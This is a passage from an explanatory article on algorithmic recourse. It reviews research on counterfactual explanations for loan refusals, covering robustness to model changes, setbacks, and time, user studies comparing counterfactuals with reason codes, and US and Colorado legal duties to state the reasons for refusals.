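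Faster search methods don't have this guarantee. In Zhou's mortgage example, the lender would approve someone with $10,000 in savings and $1,000 of debt, or someone with $40,000 in savings and $4,000 of debt. An applicant with $20,000 and $2,000 is given the larger figures as a target and goes halfway, to $30,000 and $3,000. From there, gradient descent gives the smaller figures as the target, and going halfway again returns the applicant to the start, so the cycle could in principle repeat forever. A real applicant is unlikely to give up $10,000 of savings because the new target is lower, so the loop is better evidence about the search method than about borrowers.

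Random variation in the explanations can also make people waste effort. In one simulation, a person starts midway between two targets. Each explanation names one target, more likely the nearer one, and the person goes half of the remaining way to it. In 42% of cases, at least one step undoes part of an earlier one. With five targets, the total effort is ten times that of completing the first plan.

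The effects were smaller and less consistent on real data. Zhou trained random forests on the German credit data and on census income data, and generated explanations with three search methods from the DiCE package. When people went at least 30% of the way to the suggested target each time, most succeeded within 30 applications. On the income data, going 30% or 50% of the way raised the total effort by as much as 80% for two of the methods when people chose at random from 20 suggestions. On the German data, smaller steps reduced the total effort for the same two methods. Their targets probably lay well past the decision boundary, so people who moved in small steps were approved before reaching them.

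Zhou's cost measure includes only changes in features, not the time and fees for each new application. Smaller steps meant more applications for everyone, and in most set-ups the increase was larger for women, non-white people and single people.

Most methods compute each explanation from the applicant's current data, without using any record of earlier advice. A lender could avoid much of the waste by saving the first plan and repeating its remaining steps, if the plan would still lead to approval.

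### Which change should come first?

The order of the changes affects the amount of work when one feature influences another, but not when the features change independently. In the earlier causal model, a raise of 6 also adds 3 to savings, which reduces the applicant's work only if the raise comes first.

Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2020), in *Ordered Counterfactual Explanation by Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization*, search for the changes and their order at the same time. They first estimate how much a change in each feature shifts the others. The work that remains at each step is then

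work at step k = planned change at step k − Σ (effect of step l on step k) × (work at step l)

where the sum covers all the earlier steps l. With the scales used before (10 for income and 5 for savings), the loan applicant's plan looks like this:

| Order | Work on income | Work on savings | Total in scaled units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then savings | 6 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Savings, then income | 6 | 6 | 1.8 |

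The ordered method uses an integer program to minimise distance + γ × total work, where γ sets how much the work along the way matters compared with the distance between start and finish. A longer list of changes can be less work. In an invented example with a lender that considers income and health, an ordinary method recommended raising income by 5, while the ordered method recommended raising job skill by 1 and then income by 6. One point of job skill raises income by 6 in this example, so the person would have nothing left to do at the second step.

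The formula assumes that a feature stays where the person has put it, whatever they do next, which can lead to doubtful advice. In the same example, working longer hours lowers health by 0.5, so the method recommends improving health by 3 before increasing the hours. Under the formula, this order saves half a point of work. But if longer hours harm health whenever they begin, the person will finish half a point short of the target.

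The order of some changes doesn't matter because they have no effect on one another. Kanamori and colleagues remove the restrictions on the order of these changes from the final plan, so that a person can see which changes have to wait and which can be made at any time.

They compared their program, which chose the changes and their order together, with a simpler one that chose the changes first and ordered them afterwards. On four datasets, the joint search always had the lower average cost, as expected, because it minimises that cost directly. The gain varied widely. For a neural network on the HELOC data, the cost fell from 3.35 to 1.57 under one distance measure, but for a random forest on the German data it fell only from 3.23 to 3.20. The effects between features were estimated from data, so they could be wrong.

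### Keeping several plans open

The best first step may also depend on which options it leaves open. Sokol, Small and Xuan (2023), in *Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through Counterfactual Path Geometry*, object that most methods treat each route to approval separately and ignore the steps that several routes share. In their example of a patient choosing between treatments, one drug may rule out another, so it can be wise to begin with procedures common to many therapies.

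One proposal is to compare routes by three further properties. Agency is the number of different counterfactuals a person can choose between at each point. Loss of opportunity is the drop in the share of counterfactuals the person can still reach without going back. Choice complexity reflects how early the person has to commit, and it is lower when routes divide late. A route that scores well on these properties may be longer than the shortest one, and the person taking it should decide how much extra effort the added choice is worth.

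Each change the loan applicant could make is part of two two-change plans. An applicant who gets the raise first can therefore decide later whether to save 6 or pay off 3 of debt. If an unexpected bill makes saving impossible, the raise still counts toward the plan that pays off debt. A first step that is part of several plans is probably most valuable to people who are unsure whether they can finish.

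### When the lender changes its model

If the threshold rises from 10 to 11 while the applicant is carrying out the plan, the completed plan still scores 10 and the lender refuses. Lenders also retrain their models, which changes the weights. Robust recourse means choosing a plan that will work even if the classifier changes by up to a stated amount. Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change*, look for the plan x′ with the lowest price in the worst case:

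minimise over x′ the maximum over θ of [ miss(θ, x′) + λ × distance(x, x′) ]

Here θ stands for the model's future weights, which may differ from the present ones by at most α, and the miss is a penalty for falling short of approval. A smaller λ gives approval more importance relative to the person's effort.

The amount α can limit the total change in all the weights or the change in each weight separately. In the first case, the worst change is entirely to the weight of the feature with the largest value, which for the loan applicant is income. In the second, every weight can change against the applicant at once. The table shows the plans with the lowest L1 cost within the year's limits, with costs calculated as before.

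| Possible change to the classifier | Cheapest plan that still works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Income +6, savings +6 | 1.8 |
| Threshold rises to 11 | Income +6, savings +6, debt −1 | 2.3 |
| Weights change by 0.05 in total | Income +6, savings +6, debt −1.8 | 2.7 |
| Each weight changes by up to 0.05 | Income +6, savings +6, debt −2.7 | 3.1 |

Income and savings are already at their limits, so the safety margin has to come from reducing debt. For the higher threshold, raising income by 6 and cutting debt by 4 would also be enough, at a cost of 2.6. If the weights change in either way, no plan that changes only two features works.

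Kyaw and colleagues found a similar pattern on the German credit data and on small-business loan data. When α increased, every method they tested changed more features rather than making the same changes larger. The increase was steepest for ROAR, which changed all 20 columns in the *Recourse Bench* results. With logistic regression and a very small λ, ROAR appeared to change every feature. Two algorithms that find the exact best plan for such models changed far fewer, and lowering λ added at most one or two features to their plans. Robustness therefore explains some of the extra changes, but many of ROAR's come from its inexact search.

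The exact algorithms lose their guarantee on neural networks, where they rely on a linear approximation around the applicant. They also ignore limits on what people can change. Kyaw and colleagues corrected the results afterwards, for example by allowing age to rise by no more than two years. On the German data, this correction made the plans most likely to remain valid after a model change unachievable.

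A lender could instead promise to honour its advice for, say, six months. The applicant would then not need a safety margin in case the lender adopted a new model, but the lender would have to approve some people whom the new model rates as too risky.

### Setbacks along the way

A plan can also fail because the applicant suffers a setback. *On the robustness of sparse counterfactual explanations to adverse perturbations* (Virgolin and Fracaros, 2023) distinguishes setbacks in the features that a plan changes from setbacks in the features it leaves alone.

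Someone who is trying to save 6 and has to spend 2 on a car repair can keep saving. Such a setback takes more effort to overcome but never makes the target unreachable, because the person only has to continue in a direction the plan already allows. Virgolin and Fracaros conclude that plans need no safety margin in these features, and that counting the largest likely setback as part of the cost is enough. This can change which plan is best. In their example, treating a heart patient's vitamin deficiency has a cost of 3 and treating blood pressure has a cost of 4. The largest setbacks would add 2.5 and 1, bringing the totals to 5.5 and 5 and making the blood pressure treatment the better choice. Their argument assumes that there is time to recover, which an applicant with a deadline may not have.

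Setbacks in features that the plan leaves unchanged are more dangerous. The plan "income +6, savings +6" works only if debt stays at 12. If debt grows to 13, the applicant completes both changes and still scores only 9. This applicant can pay off the extra debt, but a person cannot reverse a rise in inflation or a new conviction. A short list of changes is easier to follow, but more features must then stay the same, and the applicant may not know that they matter.

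The features a plan is meant to leave unchanged can vary in many combinations, so Virgolin and Fracaros check a plan's safety by sampling. They generate 64 random variations of these features and count how many still lead to approval. They tested this on five datasets, including ones on credit, income and criminal reoffending, and used their own judgement to set how large the setbacks could be.

When the search did not account for setbacks, reaching the target after one typically took 5 to 10 times as much effort as planned, and more than 100 times as much in some cases on the income data. On the reoffending data, setbacks in the features that should have stayed the same often made the target impossible to reach. Plans that allowed for setbacks took one to seven times as much effort as the others when nothing went wrong, but they usually needed much less extra effort when something did. The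 sampling check was less reliable than the allowance for features that change, and hardly helped on the credit data. These figures probably overstate the damage, since they count the effort of reaching the original target even if another route to approval had become shorter.

Allowing for setbacks also often added changes to the plans. On the reoffending data, the increase reached 30% of all features, or about three more changes, while some plans on the credit data needed no more changes than before. Virgolin and Fracaros point out that a stronger penalty on the number of changes would limit the increase.

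### The effect of time

Some changes in people's circumstances are trends rather than accidents. Suppose rising rent reduces the loan applicant's savings by 1 thousand a year, and the applicant takes two years to add 6 thousand to both income and savings. Savings will then be 6 thousand instead of 8 thousand, and the score will be 9. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem using causal models in which current values depend on past ones.

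Their analysis shows why it matters whether advice gives amounts to add or values to reach. If a person could set every feature to its target value by the next application, earlier trends would make no difference as long as the classifier stayed the same. But real plans change only some features, and many actions add to a value that keeps drifting.

De Toni and colleagues prove that advice based on the average effect for similar people stays optimal over time if the classifier is fixed and the statistical behaviour of the features does not change. This result does not hold when the features follow a trend. Advice tailored to one individual has a further problem, because nobody can know that person's future background factors exactly unless chance plays no part in them.

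A fixed safety margin delays the failure but cannot rule it out, because some combination of trend and delay will still make the plan fail. Asking for new advice at the end does not solve this either, because the new plan will also take time. In an example from De Toni and colleagues, Alice spends years getting a degree that a lender recommended, but by the time she finishes, the lender may want her to raise her income by 10%.

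De Toni and colleagues propose forecasting what the person's data will be when the plan should be complete. Their algorithm samples many possible futures, finds the one in which the current plan does worst, improves the plan for that case, and repeats. In simulations, plans with ordinary safety margins failed more often as the trends became stronger, and taking time into account made the advice more resilient. But the method needs a good forecast, and in the tests on artificial data they gave it the true causal equations, which no lender has.

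### Similar people, different advice

Many researchers want explanations to vary smoothly, so that two people with almost the same data get almost the same advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that for some classifiers no explanation method can both do this and provide recourse. In their theorem, an explanation provides recourse if it points everyone who can reach approval in a direction that leads there. The theorem covers SHAP and LIME, which give one number for each feature. It also covers counterfactual explanations, because the difference between the counterfactual and the person's data has the same form.

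The reason is easiest to see with one feature. A lender might approve loans of up to 5 thousand, which it considers low-risk, and loans of 15 thousand or more, which it secures against property, but refuse everything in between. Applicants can change the amount by at most 6 thousand. Someone who asks for 8 thousand can succeed only by asking for less, and someone who asks for 12 thousand only by asking for more. Between 9 and 11 thousand, either works. The advised change must be negative at 8 thousand and positive at 12 thousand, so if it varies smoothly with the amount requested, it must be zero somewhere between 9 and 11 thousand. There, the advice would tell an applicant to change nothing, even though asking for either less or more would work.

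The problem remains when several features change together. In an example with two features, a classifier refuses everyone inside a circle and approves everyone outside it. Every direction is equally good for a person exactly at the centre, while two people on opposite sides of the centre get opposite advice. Few people will be exactly at such a point, but many may be close enough that a small difference in their data would change the advice completely.

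The conflict does not arise when the classifier uses a weighted sum. The approved region is then convex, so each refused person has one closest approved point, which moves smoothly as the person's data change. Adding even a squared term can create the conflict. Fokkema and colleagues describe a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP and two methods based on the slope of the score all gave maps with the same value across the whole image, although making the background darker would have got the picture accepted.

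Fokkema and colleagues show that, for people who can change only one feature, smooth advice is possible exactly when everyone who has recourse can be assigned to a group so that no two groups touch. Each group consists of people who would be helped by changing a particular feature in a particular direction, such as raising income. Suppose a lender approves anyone with an income of 40 or savings of 20, and each applicant can raise either one by at most 5. Some rejected applicants can succeed only through income, others only through savings, and those with an income of at least 35 and savings of at least 15 can use either. This last group borders on both of the others, so however the lender assigns its members, some similar applicants will get different advice. Fokkema and colleagues leave the exact conditions for several changeable features as an open problem, because the number of possible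 directions is then infinite.

These jumps in the closest counterfactual between similar people are consistent with Zhou's result about partial progress. A person who moves towards their closest counterfactual keeps the same target, even if someone who started slightly to one side would have had a different one.

If they had to choose, Fokkema and colleagues would give up smoothness before recourse, but they would rather offer a set of options instead of one. The applicant who asks for 8 would be advised to ask for less, the one who asks for 10 to ask for either less or more, and the one who asks for 12 to ask for more. An option may appear or disappear between applicants with similar requests, but the advice no longer has to reverse at a single point. They only sketch this idea, though flipsets and methods for producing diverse counterfactuals already supply such lists. A list may be less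 helpful to someone who applies several times, because the 80% increase in cost in Zhou's experiments occurred when people chose at random from a new list after each refusal.

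## Do people do better with counterfactuals than with lists of single factors?

Many methods for generating counterfactuals are based on their designers' ideas of what would help a refused applicant. In *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) surveyed 100 such methods and found user tests for only about a fifth of them. Only seven of the papers compared methods by testing them on people. Even fewer experiments test recourse itself by asking people to read an explanation of a refusal, decide what to change and apply again.

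Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, ran three experiments of this kind. They expected counterfactuals to lead to more approvals than reason codes, but to worse plans when the applicant faced a constraint missing from the classifier's data. Their results supported only the second prediction.

### The internship task

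Upadhyay and colleagues recruited people online to act as career counsellors for college students who had failed to get an internship. Each student had between zero and five stars in each of four skills. A logistic regression, which participants never saw, made the decisions. Each extra star added 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.2 points, depending on the skill. Participants could choose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable, and each course added one star. Every student needed at least three more stars.

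The students were also struggling to pay rent and might have to drop out, so participants had to get them accepted in as few semesters as possible. Participants earned a bonus of five cents for a successful plan that took two semesters and one cent for one that took three. The time a plan took was not an input to the classifier, and neither kind of explanation accounted for it.

In some tasks, participants saw a counterfactual, which gave the star ratings of the nearest profile that the classifier would accept. In others, they saw reason codes, a ranked list of the three most important skills. Some timetables offered all the courses needed for the counterfactual within two semesters. In others, courses in the most important skill started only in the second semester, so following the counterfactual took three semesters, although another combination of courses took two.

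Upadhyay and colleagues do not report how many skills each counterfactual changed, but it was probably two. Students could complete the counterfactual in two semesters when the timetable fitted the advice. If the college offered at most one course per skill each semester, they could gain at most two stars in any one skill in that time, and they needed three. Judging by the weights, the nearest accepted profile probably had two more stars in the most important skill and one more in the second. Those stars add 2.1 points (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.5), and a shortfall of about 2.1 points fits the seven combinations of courses that led to acceptance.

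### One counterfactual or a ranked list

The first experiment compared reason codes with one counterfactual, the second with attribution bars, and the third with two counterfactuals. The table gives the average number of semesters for successful plans only. This average can range from 2 (best) to 3 (worst).

| Experiment (people analysed) | Explanation | Accepted | Semesters, timetable fits | Semesters, timetable clashes | Preferred by |
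|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (100) | One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 | 74% |
| 1 (100) | Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 | 26% |
| 2 (100) | Attribution bars | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 | 76% |
| 2 (100) | Reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 | 24% |
| 3 (102) | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 | 75% |
| 3 (102) | Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 | 25% |

In the first experiment, acceptance rates did not differ significantly between the counterfactual and reason codes. Plans based on the counterfactual were slightly faster when the timetable fitted and much slower when it clashed. With a clash, the successful ones averaged 2.90 semesters, so about nine in ten took three semesters, compared with about half of those based on reason codes.

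Participants' comments suggest why. Most of those who saw a counterfactual copied it closely, even when this meant a third semester. Those who saw reason codes mentioned time more often, and when faced with a clash, many of them chose courses in all three listed skills, most of them in the second.

The weights show how this could work. One star in the top skill is worth 0.8 points, as much as one star in the second skill and one in the third combined. A student who took one course in the top skill, two in the second and one in the third would therefore gain 2.1 points, the same as from the probable counterfactual, but a semester earlier. The ranking helped participants guess which skills could replace one another, whereas the counterfactual gave them only one combination that was certain to work.

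### More detail and more options

The second experiment tested whether more detail would make reason codes work better. Participants saw a bar for each skill, whose length was proportional to the skill's weight. The bars did not significantly change the acceptance rate, and when the timetable clashed, they made successful plans slightly slower. One participant took two courses in astronomy because its bar was almost twice as long as the others. People who saw that one skill mattered far more than the others may have been less willing to replace it.

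In the third experiment, the two counterfactuals led to acceptance much more often than reason codes did. Upadhyay and colleagues also added a timetable that allowed only one of the two to be completed in two semesters. Participants usually chose that one, and their successful plans took 2.13 semesters on average, compared with 2.34 for reason codes. But when both counterfactuals took three semesters, nearly everyone who succeeded still followed one of them, even though a faster plan existed. Some participants said they had no choice.

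A second counterfactual therefore helped when it suited the student, but it rarely led people to work out a combination of their own. A few tried to, by comparing the two profiles and guessing which skills mattered most. The experiment had no group that saw only one counterfactual, so the rise in acceptance from 78.5% to 88.1% comes from comparing people in different experiments, which is weaker evidence than the comparisons within each experiment.

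In both experiments that included counterfactuals, about three-quarters of participants preferred them. These participants liked the exact numbers and found it easier to choose courses. Those who preferred reason codes said the list left them more freedom, and one wrote that it "feels more like advice". But when the timetable clashed, the counterfactuals delayed students most, so asking people which explanation they like is a poor way to find out which helps them.

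### How far the internship results apply to loans

Upadhyay and colleagues say their findings prove that counterfactuals can fail, but don't estimate how often they do. They designed the clash so that only one of the seven successful combinations took two semesters. They argue that real applicants have many more circumstances that are missing from a lender's data, such as childcare that rules out extra shifts. This seems right, but not every such circumstance would make the counterfactual a bad choice.

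The task made lists more useful than they are likely to be for a refused borrower. The reason codes ranked skills by the classifier's true weights, so improving any skill on the list brought the student closer to acceptance. But the SHAP and LIME lists that Cheon and colleagues examined often contained no feature that could reverse the decision by itself, and for some people it wasn't obvious which way to change a feature.

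The limit of four courses also gave participants a rough idea of how much to change. Three well-chosen courses could be enough, and adding a fourth carried no penalty if it fitted into the same semesters, so a participant with a list could use all four. A borrower has no such limit as a guide. If the invented lender's letter lists only "debt too high, income too low", the applicant might pay off $4,000 of debt, reach a score of 8 and be surprised by another refusal.

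Most importantly for combinations, the classifier was a weighted sum, so gains in one skill could always make up for a lack of gains in another. With the second lender described earlier, by contrast, extra savings cannot make up for a missed payment. When features interact like this, the advantage of a ranking should shrink, and a counterfactual that names both changes should become more valuable. Upadhyay and colleagues did not test this.

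Whether a faster but less certain plan is better also depends on the applicant. The semester averages leave out failed plans, and in the third experiment reason codes led to more failures. A student about to lose their home may accept that risk. A borrower who pays a fee or undergoes a credit check for each application may prefer the slower plan that is sure to work.

The experiments compared formats that differed in several ways. Reason codes name features without amounts, while the counterfactuals gave amounts and probably changed two or more skills at once. The results therefore cannot show whether a counterfactual with several changes is better or worse than one with a single change. Testing that would require another group of participants who saw counterfactuals that changed only one skill.

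### What people learn about the classifier

Counterfactuals might also help people indirectly, by teaching them how the classifier behaves. Warren, Keane and Byrne (*Features of Explainability*, 2022) tested this with an imaginary app that judged whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. The app used five features: units of alcohol, body weight, length of the drinking session, sex, and whether the person had a full stomach. The 127 participants first judged 40 cases and saw the correct answer after each one. They then judged 40 new cases without feedback.

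In the first part, three groups received different feedback. One group saw a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. Another saw a causal explanation, for example that John was over the limit because he drank four units. Such an explanation is close to a reason code with a single reason. The control group saw only that John was over the limit.

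| Feedback | People | Correct judgements | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 41 | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal explanation | 43 | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Outcome only | 43 | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the control group, but not significantly more accurate than the group given causal explanations. It differed from the causal group much more clearly in satisfaction and trust. As in the internship task, the evidence that people liked counterfactuals was stronger than the evidence that they performed better with them. None of the groups became very good at the task, given that guessing "over" or "under" would be right about half the time.

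Participants were more accurate when the question concerned a category, such as sex or a full stomach, than when it concerned an amount. Only accuracy on categories improved between the two parts of the experiment. This happened whatever feedback people had seen. Warren and colleagues suggest that the number of possible values may explain the difference, because sex had two values in the cases people saw, while the length of the drinking session had 60.

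They propose that applicants may find a change in credit rating from "bad" to "good" easier to understand than one from 3.4 to 4.6. If so, plans that combine several amounts, such as an income of 36 and savings of 8, may be especially hard to learn from. But this experiment cannot confirm that, because every explanation changed only one feature. Participants had to work out for themselves how that feature combined with the other four.

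Other experiments had mixed results. Upadhyay and colleagues report that Celar and Byrne (2023) used the same drinking task and found that counterfactuals improved people's own decisions more than causal explanations did. They also report that in Wang and Yin (2021), feature-based explanations helped people understand a model that predicted reoffending, but not one that predicted types of forest. Counterfactuals may help people choose an action that reaches a stated goal, while information about features may help more when they have to adapt. The internship results fit this interpretation, but the tasks differ too much to establish it.

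### Exact values or ranges

An ordinary counterfactual describes one point, and people may not know what will happen if they end up near it but not exactly on it. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) compared such points with regions, which give a range for every feature. Any combination of values within these ranges is certain to lead to approval.

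The 252 participants imagined that a lender had refused them a loan. A random forest made the decisions using the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and the loan term. Each participant saw one of six versions of the explanations, which gave either points or regions and showed them as a table of numbers, a written sentence or a set of number lines. Participants then answered twelve questions. In four they chose the change most likely to win approval, in four they predicted the decision on a new application, and in four they identified the feature of an approved application that was most likely to cause a refusal if it changed slightly.

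| Measure | Exact values | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (out of 12) | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 25) | 13.49 | 18.33 |
| Confidence in predictions (out of 4) | 1.31 | 2.17 |

The style of presentation had no clear effect on understanding, but people who saw number lines answered the questions in 6.0 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 minutes for people who read sentences. Number lines may therefore be worth using for plans with many changes, although the experiment did not test whether they save more time as the number of features grows.

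Participants' descriptions of how they answered help to explain why ranges worked better. Of the 125 people who saw exact values, 45 relied on how close a new application was to the counterfactual, which can mislead them because a nearby application may be on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Of the 127 who saw ranges, 59 checked whether the new values fell within them. Some assumed that meeting more of the ranges made approval more likely, but only meeting all of them guarantees it, so someone who meets most of them could still be refused.

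Part of the difference comes from the questions themselves. People shown ranges could often read the answer off the screen, while people shown a single point had to guess where the boundary was. The study is good evidence that ranges give people useful information that points leave out, but weaker evidence that ranges make the same information easier to understand. It also measured how people answered questions, not whether they could choose and complete a plan of their own.

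Ranges also do not show every trade-off between features, although they give people room to miss a target slightly. The invented lender could promise approval to anyone with an income of 36 to 45, a debt of 8 to 12 and savings of 8 to 20. Even the weakest combination within these ranges, an income of 36, a debt of 12 and savings of 8, scores exactly 10. But an applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 12 and savings of 4 would also score 10 and get the loan, despite falling outside the range for savings. Someone who could earn more but not save more would not learn from the ranges that extra income can make up for low savings.

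People also wanted reasons for the suggested changes. Of the 252 participants, 69 said they were confused about why the explanation used particular values, especially when a suggestion seemed illogical, such as borrowing more. VanNostrand and colleagues note that such advice can make sense, because a bank may reject a small loan that would not be profitable. A counterfactual does not give this reason, even if its ranges are easy to read.

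### Suggesting what to do

People given target values must also work out how to reach them. In *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021) asked whether people would like explanations to include actions too. They showed participants three ways to explain a lending decision. A plain counterfactual gave only the required values. A specific directive added one action, such as paying off a car loan. A generic directive suggested a type of action, such as reducing total debt, and left the details to the customer.

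The participants played loan officers and ranked the three explanations for each of 15 customers. After removing people who had not engaged with the task, Singh and colleagues analysed 810 rankings from 54 people. Specific directives came first in 49% of the rankings and generic directives in 26%. Plain counterfactuals came first in 25% and last in 52%.

The choice depended on the participant and the customer. One customer, Evan, earned $30,000 and would have needed more than $42,000 for approval. The directives told him to raise his income, for example by finding another job. Many participants found this rude or unrealistic and preferred to state only the income he needed. Plain counterfactuals were also more popular for some approved customers, because they showed how far the customer was from a refusal.

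The study measured which explanations people would choose to send to someone else, not whether the explanations helped a refused person succeed. The comparison may also have put the plain counterfactuals at a disadvantage, because Singh and colleagues added filler to make them about as long as the explanations that suggested actions. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, using advice from financial websites, and did not test whether the suggested actions would produce the required values.

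When a plan involves several changes, suggesting an action could be more useful than giving another target value, since one action may change two features at once. But an instruction is even more specific than a counterfactual, so it could do more harm when it doesn't suit people, if they follow it as closely as they followed the counterfactuals in the internship task. This is a guess, because nobody in the directive study had to carry out the advice.

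Earlier claims that explanations were actionable had relied on researchers' intuition, so the same research group later developed a set of seven questions to ask recipients about actionability directly. Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024) evaluated the questions in two user studies, reported in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*. Such ratings could help identify advice that people do not know how to use, but they could not replace a test of whether people succeed, because preference and performance often diverged in the internship task.

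### Experiments on the number of changed features

Keane and colleagues cite studies as evidence of a general benefit from counterfactuals, all of which used explanations that changed one feature. They credit a research group at the University of Ulm with the first direct tests of how many features an explanation should change. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Förster, Klier and colleagues (2020) had 164 people rate explanations from several methods and found that people valued concrete, coherent and relevant explanations.

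In the Ulm group's studies, people did not favour explanations with a single change. Keane and colleagues report that explanations with two or three changes got much better ratings, while Warren and colleagues report that people preferred three or four. Either result is evidence against the assumption that fewer changes are always better. But the explanations came from different methods, and Keane and colleagues give the number of changes as a median for each set of explanations. The methods may also have differed in other ways that affected the ratings, such as which features they changed and how realistic the results were.

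Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues made a similar comparison in *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, asking people to assess feature attributions, counterfactuals and more complex counterfactuals. This is close to comparing single-feature with multi-feature explanations, but the study measured how valuable people considered the explanations. A person can value a fuller account of a refusal and still find the plan for reversing it too demanding, as Tominaga and colleagues' loan study suggested.

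Researchers cannot fill this gap by calculating sparsity or other measures instead of asking people. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared widely used automated measures with people's ratings on three datasets. Combining more measures did not predict the ratings better, and often predicted them worse.

No one appears to have tested whether refused people are more likely to get approved after receiving a counterfactual with several changes than after receiving one with a single change, with everything else kept the same. Such an experiment would need to include both people who can succeed through one change and people who need a combination. The invented lender's applicant, for example, could succeed through a raise alone if there were no one-year limits, but needs a combination when the limits apply. Comparing both kinds of counterfactual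 with a ranked list, in both groups, would show whether people benefit from the additional changes themselves or only from learning the exact amounts.

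## Do legal duties to explain call for single reasons or combinations?

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders to discriminate and, since amendments in 1976, has entitled refused applicants to reasons. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and a statement of reasons must contain the specific reasons for the refusal. The same duty applies when a lender revokes credit or refuses to lend roughly the amount requested. Regulation B, a federal rule that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, sets out the details.

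### Principal reasons under Regulation B

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the part of Regulation B on refusals, requires lenders to state the principal reasons. Lenders can't just write that the applicant missed the passing score or fell short of internal standards. The customary limit of four reasons comes from the official comments on the rule, which set no maximum but describe more than four as unlikely to help. The comments also don't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short.

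The comments describe two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. The invented lender's average applicant has an income of 38, a debt of 7 and savings of 8. Suppose that the averages for those who only just pass are 36, 10 and 5.

| Feature | Points below the average applicant | Points below those who only just passed |
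|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 3 |
| Debt | 5 | 2 |
| Savings | 3 | 1.5 |

One method ranks debt first and the other ranks income first. Both assess one factor at a time, so neither shows which combinations of changes would be enough. If the letter lists all three factors, the refused applicant can't tell whether to improve one, two or all of them, although improving any two within the year's limits would be enough.

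Both methods also assume that each factor adds its own points to the score, as in a weighted sum. When features interact in a model, someone first has to divide the score among them, for example with SHAP, and the resulting lists often contain no feature that could reverse the refusal by itself.

An applicant may also receive a second list. If the lender used a credit bureau's score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires disclosure of up to four key factors behind that score, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. These factors explain the bureau's score and do not replace the lender's own reasons. An applicant could improve every factor on the bureau's list and still not meet the lender's criteria.

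### Could the notice carry a joint change?

The official sample letters give applicants no target values. In the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, the letter for credit scoring systems gives four reasons: insufficient bank references, type of occupation, insufficient credit experience, and the number of recent inquiries. Another form has a checklist of 23 reasons and a space for others. Two of the 23 relate one figure to another: "Excessive obligations in relation to income" and "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". A reader can tell that either figure might change, but not by how much.

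A counteroffer, for which the appendix also has a sample letter, is closer to a multi-feature counterfactual. The lender refuses the loan as requested but states the terms on which it would lend, which could combine a smaller amount with a shorter period. The applicant only has to accept. But lenders have no duty to make such offers or keep them open for any set time, and a counteroffer changes the loan rather than the applicant's finances.

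Lenders may design their own forms, so a lender could add a plan such as "income 36 and savings 8" to the notice, but it could not send the plan instead of the reasons. Under the comments, it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even one whose relevance is obscure, such as the age of a car. The applicant's easiest plan leaves debt unchanged, although debt is where the applicant falls furthest short of the average applicant, so a notice containing only this plan would omit a principal reason. An applicant who wants to understand the refusal and also reverse it needs both the reasons and the plan.

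### Federal guidance on AI-based refusals

The CFPB once had two circulars on the subject. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), dealt with refusals based on complex algorithms. In the second, 2023-03, the CFPB said that lenders using AI may not rely on the sample checklist if its reasons do not specifically and accurately describe the refusal.

Neither is in force as guidance. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both among the documents withdrawn on 12 May 2025, and no replacement appears to have followed. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* reports that the agency withdrew 67 documents that day and said the withdrawals were not necessarily final.

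The withdrawal left lenders' statutory duties in place, because a circular cannot create or remove them. The official comments in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still stood in August 2026, including the requirement that reasons accurately describe the factors a lender actually scored. The second circular's main point also appears in the comments on the sample forms, which say that a lender does not meet its duty by ticking the closest reason on the list if the real factor was something else. The withdrawal did remove an official statement that complexity is no excuse, and applicants may find it harder to get the agency to act.

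### Colorado from January 2027

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the state's 2024 law on AI. It covers automated systems that materially influence decisions on lending, employment, housing, insurance, education, health care and public benefits. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

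Within 30 days of a refusal, the company must describe in plain language the decision and the system's part in it. It must also explain how to find out which types and sources of personal data the system used. The person can then ask how to correct inaccurate data and, to the extent commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and enough information to understand the principal factors behind the system's output.

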